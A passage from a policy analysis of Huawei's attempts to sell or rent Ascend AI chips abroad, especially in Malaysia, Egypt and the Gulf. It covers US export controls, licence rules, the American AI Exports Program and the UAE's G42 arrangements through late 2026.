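Saudi Arabia was a better prospect because its government had worked with Huawei on AI for years. The possible buyer was SDAIA, the state authority for data and AI. But a Saudi state-backed AI fund had said it would divest from China if Washington asked, according to a copy of Bloomberg's report in Advisor Perspectives (2025), and it was unclear whether SDAIA would go ahead. Four months later, the US government approved chips equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s for the Saudi company Humain and the same amount for G42 in the UAE, as Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported.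 SDAIA could still have bought from Huawei after that, but it would have had much less reason to.

The Jerusalem Post described the status of the Thai talks as unclear, and neither a decision by the buyer nor a delivery has become public. A few thousand 910Bs might have been more useful to a Thai buyer than to a Gulf one, because Thailand had no American deal on the Gulf's scale.

Besides offering to sell these customers its older 910B chips, Huawei offered them remote access to CloudMatrix 384, a system in China that links 384 of the newer 910C chips. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Looks to Sell Ascend 910B in UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2025) explains that Huawei had too few 910Cs to export them.

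American officials disagreed about what the offers meant. According to Advisor Perspectives, some worried that large exports of American chips could benefit Beijing, and wanted to use Nvidia's dominance to impose stricter security conditions on foreign data centres. They pointed out that Huawei was offering only a few thousand chips, and not its best ones, so Washington did not need to hurry. They were right about the Gulf in 2025, but the argument is weaker for Egypt, where Huawei offered its newest series a year later.

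### Malaysia's announcement and retraction

Two months before those offers, on 19 May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched a more ambitious project to run Chinese models on Chinese chips inside Malaysia. She called it the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure. A local company, Skyvast Cloud, would operate the system, which would host a DeepSeek model. According to Developing Telecoms, Teo called this the first national-scale "sovereign" language model in Malaysia and DeepSeek's first such deployment outside China.

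The speech came at a bad time for Malaysia, days after the US Commerce Department had issued its warning about Ascend chips. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, publicly treated the speech as a sign that China had begun to export its whole AI stack. Shortly afterwards Teo's office retracted her remarks about Huawei. On 21 May the investment and trade ministry said that the government had not developed, supported or managed the project.

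Malaysian officials also had to consider Beijing's reaction. China had threatened legal consequences for anyone who helped carry out the American measures, according to Fortune (2025). The ministry avoided taking a side. It said that Malaysia complied with export controls and reaffirmed the country's "sovereign right" to make policy in its own interest, as The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025) reported.

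American pressure is the most likely reason for the retraction, since it came so soon after Sacks's response. Teo's office gave no reason, however. Another possible reason is that a deputy minister who spoke at the launch of Skyvast's private project had made it sound like a government programme. That would explain the ministry's statement, but probably not why the retraction came so quickly.

### How many chips reached Malaysia?

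Teo said eight Ascend chips powered the first part of the system. But Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia, according to a Bloomberg story republished in Taipei Times (2025).

Both statements could be true. Skyvast was working with Leadyo, a Chinese firm that tests and validates chips, and could have borrowed the hardware or bought it through another company. Or Teo may have been wrong about the chips. Her office withdrew her comments on Huawei's role without correcting individual facts, so it is hard to tell.

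The eight chips, if they existed, would have filled one server. The project centred on the AlterMatic DT250, a server that holds eight processors, according to CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification*. DeepSeek's largest model at the time had 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Eight 910Bs have 512 gigabytes of memory in total, so they could not have held the full model without further compression. Eight 910Cs could have held it, or Skyvast could have used a smaller DeepSeek model. Either way, one server can support a demonstration or a small office, but it can't provide AI for a country of about 35 million people.

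Press accounts differ on whether the planned 3,000 units were individual chips or servers with eight chips each. Skyvast's budget strongly suggests they were chips. CRN Asia reported that the partners had set aside $60 million for the processors, or $20,000 per unit, which is a plausible price for one AI chip but far too little for an eight-chip server. The plan was therefore about 50% larger than Huawei's later offer to Egypt.

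Nobody has publicly confirmed that the rest of the chips arrived. In July 2025, The Exchange Asia described the delivery as apparently unresolved. Malaysia also tightened its rules on AI chips. Its trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said certain activities involving them would require a permit, according to the state news agency Bernama. He said the rule was meant to protect the semiconductor supply chain and Malaysia's AI industry, and added in the same statement that Malaysia was negotiating a trade agreement with the United States.

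### Malaysia reconsiders in 2026

In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Malaysian government was leaning towards buying from Huawei. The government wanted hardware for its $494 million national AI project, which Telekom Malaysia had won a public tender to manage, according to Kannan (2026) in *Malaysia Reportedly Eyeing Huawei Chips for RM2 Billion Sovereign AI Push*. Telekom Malaysia already used Huawei equipment in its cloud network, but its existing AI computing service ran on Nvidia chips.

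Officials were looking at the 910C because Huawei was still making the 950 series in limited numbers. Stan noted that the 910C was one of the chips Washington had singled out in its warning, and that no government had yet openly defied that warning.

The size of the possible order is unknown. If Malaysia spent half the budget on chips, at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, it could buy about 12,000. That would be six times Huawei's offer to Egypt, and about 3% of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei could probably supply that many. But the 910C depends on foreign memory that Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up in 2026, so a long delay might force Malaysia to switch to the 950 series.

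Kannan says data protection is the main reason for the project. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had raised concerns about the US CLOUD Act, and the new system would store government, military and intelligence data. Those concerns are a reason to avoid American cloud companies, but not Nvidia chips that Telekom Malaysia would own and run itself.

Price is a more convincing explanation. Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) reports that Huawei was offering steep discounts during a worldwide memory chip shortage that could last until 2030. Huawei could sell all its chips in China, so discounts abroad would only make sense if it thought a first foreign government customer would help it win others. One person familiar with the talks said Malaysia saw any decision as purely commercial, according to *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження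 США* ("Malaysia considers Huawei chips for an AI project despite US warning") (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian translation of Bloomberg's report.

The government treated the matter as more than commercial. Kannan reported that officials from its National Security Council were due in Washington later that month to discuss American concerns. The government was also considering a further tender in which Nvidia and AMD could compete. Malaysia, like Egypt, could gain from letting both sides know that it might buy from Huawei. It had not announced a supplier as of 8 September (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*), and it appears not to have announced one by early December.

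### Anwar's terms for both countries

In November 2026 a new US rule required companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to apply for US licences for the most advanced American chips. It also restricted exports to overseas data centres where Chinese companies train AI models. Malaysia asked Washington to clarify the rule and began investigating allegations that companies had re-exported chips. It planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had the official requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

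Anwar then said in an interview that Malaysia would respect a condition barring an American company from exporting to China, because that was part of the company's agreement with its own government, but that this would not stop Malaysia from working with Chinese companies. AsiaOne's *US chip curbs won't impact Malaysia's China ties, PM says* (2026) also quotes him on foreign investors who want government help to protect their supply chains: "You want our help? Yes. You pay."

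He repeated the position in parliament on 1 December. Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by US companies go only to the United States, but would not let Washington impose similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere. He said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted its semiconductor industry to advance, and mentioned Google's $15 billion project there. He had already told Trump this at a meeting in Manila, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

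Most of this concerns factories, and Anwar did not say which chips Telekom Malaysia would use. He rejects American control over Chinese companies in Malaysia, so his position would allow the government to buy from Huawei, but his dependence on American investment gives him a strong reason not to. A $494 million computing project is small beside Google's $15 billion, and Washington could respond to a Huawei purchase by slowing licences for the private data centres. But the new rule also makes the supply of Nvidia's chips less certain for everyone in the region, which is a reason to have a second supplier. Thailand is in the same position, and buyers there may be more interested in Huawei's chips than they were in 2025.

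### South Korea and Latin America

Huawei has also promoted the 950 series in South Korea, where it faces a harder task than in Malaysia or Egypt. South Korea is an American ally whose companies can buy Nvidia's chips, and two of them, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply memory to Nvidia. Korean firms might still want a cheaper second supplier, especially for inference. Promotion is a much earlier stage of selling than the bid in Egypt or the evaluation in Malaysia.

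Huawei may be planning to rent out access to Ascend chips in Latin America rather than sell them. In June 2026 Mark Chen, who runs Huawei's cloud business in the region, said the company was considering deploying the chips there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Chen's business rents out computing, so he was probably talking about chips in Huawei's own data centres. Brazil would be an obvious place for them because it is a large market and now also needs American licences for the most advanced chips.

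### Renting the chips through Huawei's cloud

A foreign buyer of Huawei's chips owns them, decides who uses them and can keep its data on its own premises. If Huawei rents the chips out instead, it keeps the hardware and can reassign it when the contract ends. Renting therefore lets Huawei serve foreign customers without permanently giving up chips that many Chinese customers are waiting for. It could also let foreign developers try its CANN software before buying chips.

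Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, two months after its launch in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says the service can sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes.

Recovery time matters because large clusters break down often. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 1,024 would have a failure about every 43 hours, or 22 times in 40 days. At 10 minutes each, recoveries would take less than four hours in total, plus the time to redo work done since the last saved copy of the model. At 30% utilization, the 1,024-chip version of the service could train a model with 100 billion weights on about 1.8 trillion tokens in 40 days. The reliability figures are Huawei's own, and a customer's model may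 run less smoothly than the company's.

There is no public figure for how much Ascend capacity Huawei's cloud has outside China. TechNode doesn't report how many chips the overseas service uses or where they are. "Available to overseas customers" could mean servers in Singapore or São Paulo, or an account that connects to servers in China. At least part of the answer is servers in China, since the CloudMatrix system offered in 2025 was there, as is the Shantou cluster. Huawei's Cairo cloud region is not known to contain Ascend chips.

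The eight disputed Ascend chips in Malaysia are the only ones outside China with a published quantity and location. The real total is probably higher, since Huawei's Eric Xu told reporters in September 2026 that the company was supplying small quantities of 950-series systems to a few unnamed countries.

The American warning also covers customers who rent Ascend chips, since the Commerce Department referred to the chips' use "anywhere in the world". Renting makes a violation harder to detect, because no hardware crosses a border and a company's cloud bill is private. But it would not suit Malaysia's project, since the government wants to keep its intelligence data away from American courts and would gain little by sending it to Guangdong instead.

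### Would China's own controls stop an export?

Huawei may also need Beijing's permission for some of what it sells abroad. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

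It is unclear whether the draft would cover a cluster like the one Huawei offered Egypt. China's rules on technology exports mainly deal with know-how, such as designs, patents and technical services, while finished goods come under separate rules, so Ascend servers might not need a technology licence to leave the country. But Huawei offered much more than servers. Its engineers would have to design the network and make more than a thousand chips work together, and they might have to teach Egyptians to do the same. This help looks much more like an export of cluster technology.

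The models could also need permission, because the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas. If its models were on the final list, iFlytek might have to apply before installing recognition software on Egyptian servers. The draft exempts models already published openly, so the same servers could run DeepSeek's open models without permission. It also exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so Huawei would probably face fewer problems renting out chips that stay in China than building a cluster in Cairo. However, that exemption concerns the use of models and may not cover renting whole clusters.

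Beijing is unlikely to block the Egyptian sale, because it wants Chinese companies to win such contracts and Xi had just promised Egypt more cooperation on AI. A licence requirement would still add time to Huawei's 12-month schedule, and Egypt might then need a second government's approval to expand the system.

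## What does the United States do to limit the spread of Chinese AI chips?

The United States tries to keep Huawei's AI chips scarce by restricting the tools and memory Huawei needs. It also warns buyers that using the chips may break US export rules, although no American law plainly forbids a foreign government from buying them. Washington decides which countries can have American chips, and since 2025 it has also promoted those chips abroad. These two policies conflict in Egypt, because Nvidia and AMD can't ship chips there without a licence from the department that is supposed to help them sell.

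### Controls on chipmaking tools and memory

American export law mainly covers goods that leave the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, it also covers some goods made abroad with American technology. If a factory makes a chip with American software, or with a machine derived from American technology, the US government can require a licence before anyone sends that chip to certain buyers. Nearly every advanced chip factory has such machines.

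The Commerce Department began using these powers against China's AI chip industry as a whole in October 2022. When its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules a year later, it said it wanted to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). That rule created eight new categories of controlled goods and revised eight others, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). It also extended American jurisdiction to more foreign-made products, including memory that South Korean companies make in South Korea. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* gives the aims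 as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry.

The bureau then dealt with front companies. In 2024 analysts had found a processor die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, although TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless it comes from an approved designer or the factory can show that it is not one. In November 2026 the bureau reduced the number of ways a factory can show this.

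The controls act on chipmakers and their suppliers, so they don't depend on what Egypt or Malaysia decides. Their success depends on timing and enforcement. After the December 2024 rule, Huawei kept production going with stockpiled and smuggled memory. The controls also limit only how many chips Huawei can make, not where it sends them.

### The Ascend guidance of May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), issued on 13 May, warned that anyone who used certain Chinese AI chips, even outside the United States, risked violating US export controls. It named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

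Huawei probably designed the chips with American software, or had them made on machines derived from American technology, so they fall under American export controls through the direct product rule. Huawei would then have needed a licence to send its design files to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to send back the finished chips. Huawei's place on the Entity List could trigger a further licence requirement. The bureau thinks it highly likely that such licences were necessary, and that making the chips without them broke the rules.

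General Prohibition 10, an older part of the export regulations, extends the legal risk to everyone who handles the chips afterwards. Much like a law against handling stolen goods, it bars anyone who knows that an item is linked to an export violation from buying, selling, financing, storing, using or servicing it. The regulations count awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge, and the bureau used those words in its guidance, so anyone who has read the guidance will find it hard to claim they didn't know.

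Buyers can protect themselves by asking the supplier to confirm that it had the necessary licences. Huawei almost certainly couldn't confirm this for its Ascend chips. The bureau also promised not to pursue anyone who obtains a chip only to examine what that individual chip can do, for example by destructive testing. A pilot cluster running a ministry's own models wouldn't seem to qualify for this exemption.

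The 950 series that Huawei offered Egypt is not on the list, which predates it. But the bureau described the list as illustrative and applied its presumption to any Chinese-designed chip above the performance limits in the export rules. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

A chip is over the limit if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. The 950DT performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, so choosing that model wouldn't avoid Egypt's legal problem. The legal argument would no longer hold if Chinese factories made such chips entirely with Chinese tools and software, but that is probably years away.

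### A change of wording, and no known penalties

The department originally stated in a press release that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. Within days it replaced that sentence with a warning about the "risks" of using Chinese chips. Under the revised text, a buyer could prove that a particular chip was made legally, and officials can choose whom to pursue.

Lawyers still read the guidance broadly. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes it as "effectively requiring a license" for any use of the chips. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* notes that the guidance applies to non-Americans and covers financing. In Egypt, it could therefore affect the ministry, the contractor that installed the servers, and a bank that lent money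 for them.

As of early December 2026, the United States does not appear to have publicly penalised anyone for using Ascend chips outside China, where there have been few known users. The guidance also covers the many users inside China, but punishing them all would mean pursuing much of the country's AI industry.

The possible penalties include prison, fines and loss of export privileges, which means being cut off from American goods. Prison and fines mean little to an Egyptian ministry. Losing access to American goods could do harm, particularly to a private contractor that also works with Nvidia's chips. But imposing that penalty would shut out a customer Washington wants American companies to win, so it is more useful as a threat.

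American pressure may also be losing its effect, since Malaysia was considering the 910C only 16 months after disowning its first Huawei project. China's commerce ministry objected that the American move would harm long-term cooperation (Broadband Breakfast, 2025). Beijing later threatened legal action, so a company with business in both countries could break Chinese rules by openly obeying American ones.

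### The licence requirement that covers Egypt

The United States has much firmer control over its own companies' chips. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended its licence requirement for AI chip exports, which had applied to China, to several dozen other countries. It used existing country lists. China is in Country Group D:5, for countries under American arms embargoes. Egypt is in Group D:4, which Washington drew up over concerns about missile technology, so the requirement applied to Egypt even though it had done nothing in particular with AI chips.

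The requirement was meant largely to prevent diversion, in which a buyer passes chips on to China. It applies to foreign distributors as well as American sellers. The November 2026 rule kept the requirement for these groups and added Malaysia and four other countries, where officials saw a higher risk of diversion. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), shipments to American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

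| Destination | Licence to sell to a local buyer | Licence for an American company's own data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Required | Required |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Required since November 2026 | Not required if reported |
| Kenya | Not normally required | Not normally required |
| China | Required | Required |

Microsoft could thus install Nvidia chips in its own data centre near Kuala Lumpur without a licence, but would need one to do the same in Cairo. This is odd, given that Washington is courting Egypt, and the department could change it.

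The licence requirement is least effective where Huawei is a realistic alternative. If the United States refuses a licence, or attaches conditions that the Egyptian police or army won't accept, it keeps American chips out of Egypt without stopping Huawei from selling its own there.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the bargaining that followed

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences to export AI chips almost anywhere, with exceptions that depended on the country. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners would have had nearly unrestricted access, while countries under arms embargoes, including China, would have been shut out. Most others, including Egypt, were in the middle tier, where each country could have received about 50,000 H100-class chips over three years, with more for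 companies that met strict security standards or governments that made an agreement with Washington.

Adeli rightly argues that this arrangement kept many longstanding American partners in the Middle East out of the trusted group, and that Egypt was never likely to join it. But the rule's exception for small orders would have let a buyer outside the embargoed countries receive up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Huawei's offer to Egypt is equivalent to about 1,015 H100s on paper, so an American company could probably have matched it under the Biden rule with less paperwork than it faces now.

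Chip companies and several allied governments objected to the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce it. Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* reported that a replacement was to follow, but the rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it was unclear during that time which parts still applied. The bureau formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026 and did not replace its tiers with new ones.

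Countries have negotiated individually for access to American chips. Washington approved large quantities for companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and Adeli reports that in July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the Emirates into the country group it uses for close allies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) reports a 23 November agreement that allows exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips to Qatar. (Trump has ordered officials to write "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI".) At $40,000 each, even $10 billion would buy 250,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips.

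Bargaining lets Washington ask for different things from different countries, and a government with a lot to invest can get good terms. Egypt has less to offer, and no comparable agreement with it has been made public. Its officials also have no published requirements to consult if they want one. Under the tiers, though they were unwelcome, Egypt would have known how many chips it could import.

### Closing the cloud loophole

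Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centres in third countries could therefore serve Chinese customers without a licence.

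Under the November rule, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies that are based in China or another embargoed country, or whose owners are based in one. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk being refused chips in future. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

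This matters to the Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy venture, which plans to rent out Nvidia chips in Egypt. Its first 20 MW of capacity could power about 13,000 H100s, so renting roughly 6% of them to Chinese companies would bring the venture to the threshold. The partners would have to check who owns their customers, which could be awkward in a country with many Chinese businesses.

The rule limits Chinese access to American chips and doesn't directly affect sales of Chinese ones, but it could indirectly reduce or increase Huawei's exports. Chinese developers who lose their rented Nvidia chips will want more Ascend chips at home, leaving fewer for Egypt. But a foreign operator worried about American licences has a new reason to try Huawei.

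### The American AI Exports Program

Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme for selling American AI abroad. The department announced the programme's launch on 21 October, the last day allowed, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. It then consulted industry before asking for proposals in April 2026.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited companies to form standing teams that could supply everything from chips to applications. American officials would show the selected packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". The program excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). A team presumably couldn't include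 DeepSeek's models in its package, but an Egyptian customer could still download them later.

The Commerce Department received 78 applications to the US AI export program by the end of June, three times as many as it had expected. Officials also complained that they had too few staff for their growing commercial work abroad, according to IANS (2026), in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*. The Commerce Secretary chooses among the applicants after consulting the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. The department named its first 33 teams on 16 November, nearly 16 months after Trump's order. Huawei's bid had become public in August, before the department had named any teams.

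*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes the benefits for selected teams: priority in diplomatic contacts, faster export licence reviews, and priority referral to federal lenders. Salesforce's package is largely cloud software and AI agents that run on American infrastructure. It might interest an Egyptian ministry that wants to automate its paperwork, but it is a poor substitute for the police and military system that Huawei reportedly offered.

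A second phase opened for applications on 30 November and suits Egypt better. Companies can now form a team for a single deal and need to supply only the layers it requires. Nvidia and Microsoft could use it to answer a tender for a government cloud without finding a partner for every possible application.

By early December the programme had produced a list of packages, but no publicly reported sale had clearly resulted from it. The department is also setting up a national centre to promote these exports. In August, two weeks before the Egyptian bid became public, the State Department started a separate effort to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

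In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June that the US government might approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. A sale to a rich Gulf state could easily be such a deal. Egypt would be a better test of whether the program leads to deals that companies would not otherwise pursue, since American AI companies had shown little interest in its government until Huawei bid.

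### Who would pay

Selection leads to a referral, but the lenders still make their own decisions. Under the executive order, the Economic Diplomacy Action Group coordinates support from several agencies. The Export-Import Bank provides loans and guarantees, the Development Finance Corporation provides investment and political risk insurance, and the Trade and Development Agency pays for feasibility studies. Egypt is a lower-middle-income country of the kind the Development Finance Corporation was created to support, so it should qualify more easily than the Gulf states.

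Cheap credit would help, but it wouldn't greatly reduce the cost of a project this size. If Egypt borrowed $100 million, roughly what Huawei's whole system might cost, and repaid it in five equal yearly instalments, cutting the interest rate from 8% to 4% would save about $13 million in total. Chinese state banks could offer similar terms.

An American lender would also face a political difficulty, because it would have to explain why it was using public money to equip a system that might search a whole population's records. Private investment in an ordinary commercial data centre would be easier to justify.

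### Selling and restricting in the same week

The bureau announced the November rule on Sunday the 15th and put it on public display the next day, when another part of the Commerce Department named the 33 export teams. American officials could therefore offer Malaysia AI packages in the same week that they required its companies to apply for licences to buy the chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Agencies rarely say this about their own regulations, and it suggests that the officials who want to sell more chips and those who want tighter controls still disagree.

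A chip sold with no conditions can end up being used by a Chinese company, which the controls are meant to prevent. But a licence gives Washington leverage only if the customer is willing to wait for it. The Gulf states were willing to wait because they wanted far more computing power than Huawei could offer. Egypt's tender is small enough for Huawei to supply in full, so Egypt has less reason to wait.

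### What an American supplier needs before it can ship to Egypt

Suppose Nvidia and Microsoft decided to offer Egypt about 400 B300s, enough to match Huawei's bid on most measures of training power. They would have to do the following:

1. **Classify the chips.** A B300 is far above the performance limit, as are AMD's competing products. Putting the chips inside a server doesn't avoid the requirement.
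2. **Identify everyone involved.** The bureau will want to know which ministry is buying and whether the army or police will use the system. If Huawei or iFlytek took part in the transaction, the Entity List could require another licence. That would make it hard for Egypt to have Huawei build a data centre around Nvidia's chips.
3. **Apply for the licence.** The bureau consults other departments, normally including War, State and Energy. They have 90 days to reach a decision or send the case to the president, but time spent obtaining assurances from the Egyptian government doesn't count.
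4. **Agree on conditions.** Washington might limit who can use the chips, require inspections or forbid access by Chinese staff.
5. **Arrange the money.** If Egypt needed an American loan, the lender would carry out its own review.
6. **Keep to the terms after delivery.** Moving the chips to a different Egyptian agency, or renting a large number to Chinese companies, could require fresh permission.

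The companies could also apply for selection under the new phase of the exports programme, though the law doesn't require it. The first selection took 139 days from the closing date. If a team applied for the Egyptian deal on 30 November and waited as long, it would hear in mid-April 2027. A licence application filed only then could take until mid-July. If the companies applied for both at once, they might have the licence by the end of February.

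Even the slower schedule is shorter than the 12 months Huawei wanted for construction, so the paperwork alone needn't lose an American bidder the contract. The greater problem comes before Egypt signs, when Huawei can describe its whole system but the American bidder can't promise delivery or say what conditions will apply until the US government has decided. The United States could solve much of this by agreeing on terms with Egypt in advance, but it has announced no such agreement.

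## How did the Gulf states choose between American and Chinese technology?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia chose American chips for their biggest AI data centres. They still buy Chinese cameras, telecoms equipment and cloud services, and Saudi Arabia has commissioned an AI model from a Chinese company. Neither could get computing on the scale it wanted from China, since Huawei could offer only a few thousand older chips in 2025. The harder decision was how many Chinese ties to give up to get Nvidia's chips. The UAE seems to have given up more than Saudi Arabia, and the US government has given it better terms.

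### G42 drops its Chinese suppliers

Most of the UAE's large AI projects run through G42, an Abu Dhabi company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. G42's commitments therefore carry nearly the same weight as the state's.

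G42 used to work with both sides. It had Huawei equipment in its data centres and stakes in Chinese technology firms, and American officials worried that it could pass advanced technology to China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Two months later its investment arm said it had sold its Chinese holdings, which had included shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

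Microsoft then bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security. Microsoft announced the purchase in April 2024, though Alhurra's *Digital Dead Heat in the Desert* dates it to 2025. Microsoft has since said it plans to invest $15 billion in the UAE to expand its AI data centres there.

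G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers nearly two years before Washington approved large chip exports to it in November 2025. That order of events could worry a government thinking of doing the same.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and the UAE announced a campus of AI data centres with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). G42 would lead a consortium with American partners and start with 1 GW, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia's chips. The UAE also agreed to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

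The first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE, has a budget of $30 billion, or $30 million per megawatt. That is six times the announced price per megawatt of the Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy site in Egypt, and close to what a data centre costs with its chips included.

The war with Iran has changed the plan. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. In September several people familiar with the project told Reuters that later stages would probably be spread around the country. Officials were considering putting some buildings underground, storing the most sensitive data inside mountains, and adding missile and drone interceptors. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

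The first part of the campus was finished on time. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December that two buildings with 200 MW of capacity were complete. The article's photo caption calls this the first phase, though in May 2025 the first phase had meant 1 GW. The two buildings make up 4% of the campus's planned capacity, but they match the eventual goal for Egypt's largest project.

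It isn't clear how much of the 200 MW is in use. The buildings could run about 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, at 2 kilowatts per chip. But a finished building may still lack chips, and engineers have to test a large cluster before customers can use it.

### Permission for chips, and an upgrade in July 2026

In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain, the Saudi state-backed company. At about $40,000 a chip, each company's share was worth around $1.4 billion. The department said both companies would have to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it didn't publish the details. G42's chips would have filled only about a third of the 200 MW now built.

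The UAE got a much better arrangement eight months later. On 10 July the department moved it from Country Group D:4, where it had been alongside Egypt and Saudi Arabia, to A:5, a preferred export group. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) confirms Adeli's account of the move.

Membership of Country Group A:5 would normally end the licence requirement for AI chips, but the US Commerce Department kept the requirement for the UAE, except for a list of approved recipients. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) disputed press reports that advanced chips were licence-free for the whole country.

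| Recipient in the UAE | Licence for AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not required |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud company | Not required until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Not required |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones and government contractors | Required until approved |

The exemption applies only if the company that receives the chips and everyone who will use them are on the list. The general bans on certain buyers and uses still apply, so G42 couldn't pass its chips on to a company on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security also keeps an export control officer in the UAE to help stop smuggling.

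The oddest condition is that G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again. The department doesn't define the phrase, which could mean moving their headquarters or selling a large share to Americans. Either would be a remarkable step for G42, which the UAE's national security adviser controls. The deadline also gives Washington a chance to check whether G42 has kept its promises about China.

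Other companies in the UAE can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, whereas an ordinary licence application for Egypt can take 90 days or more.

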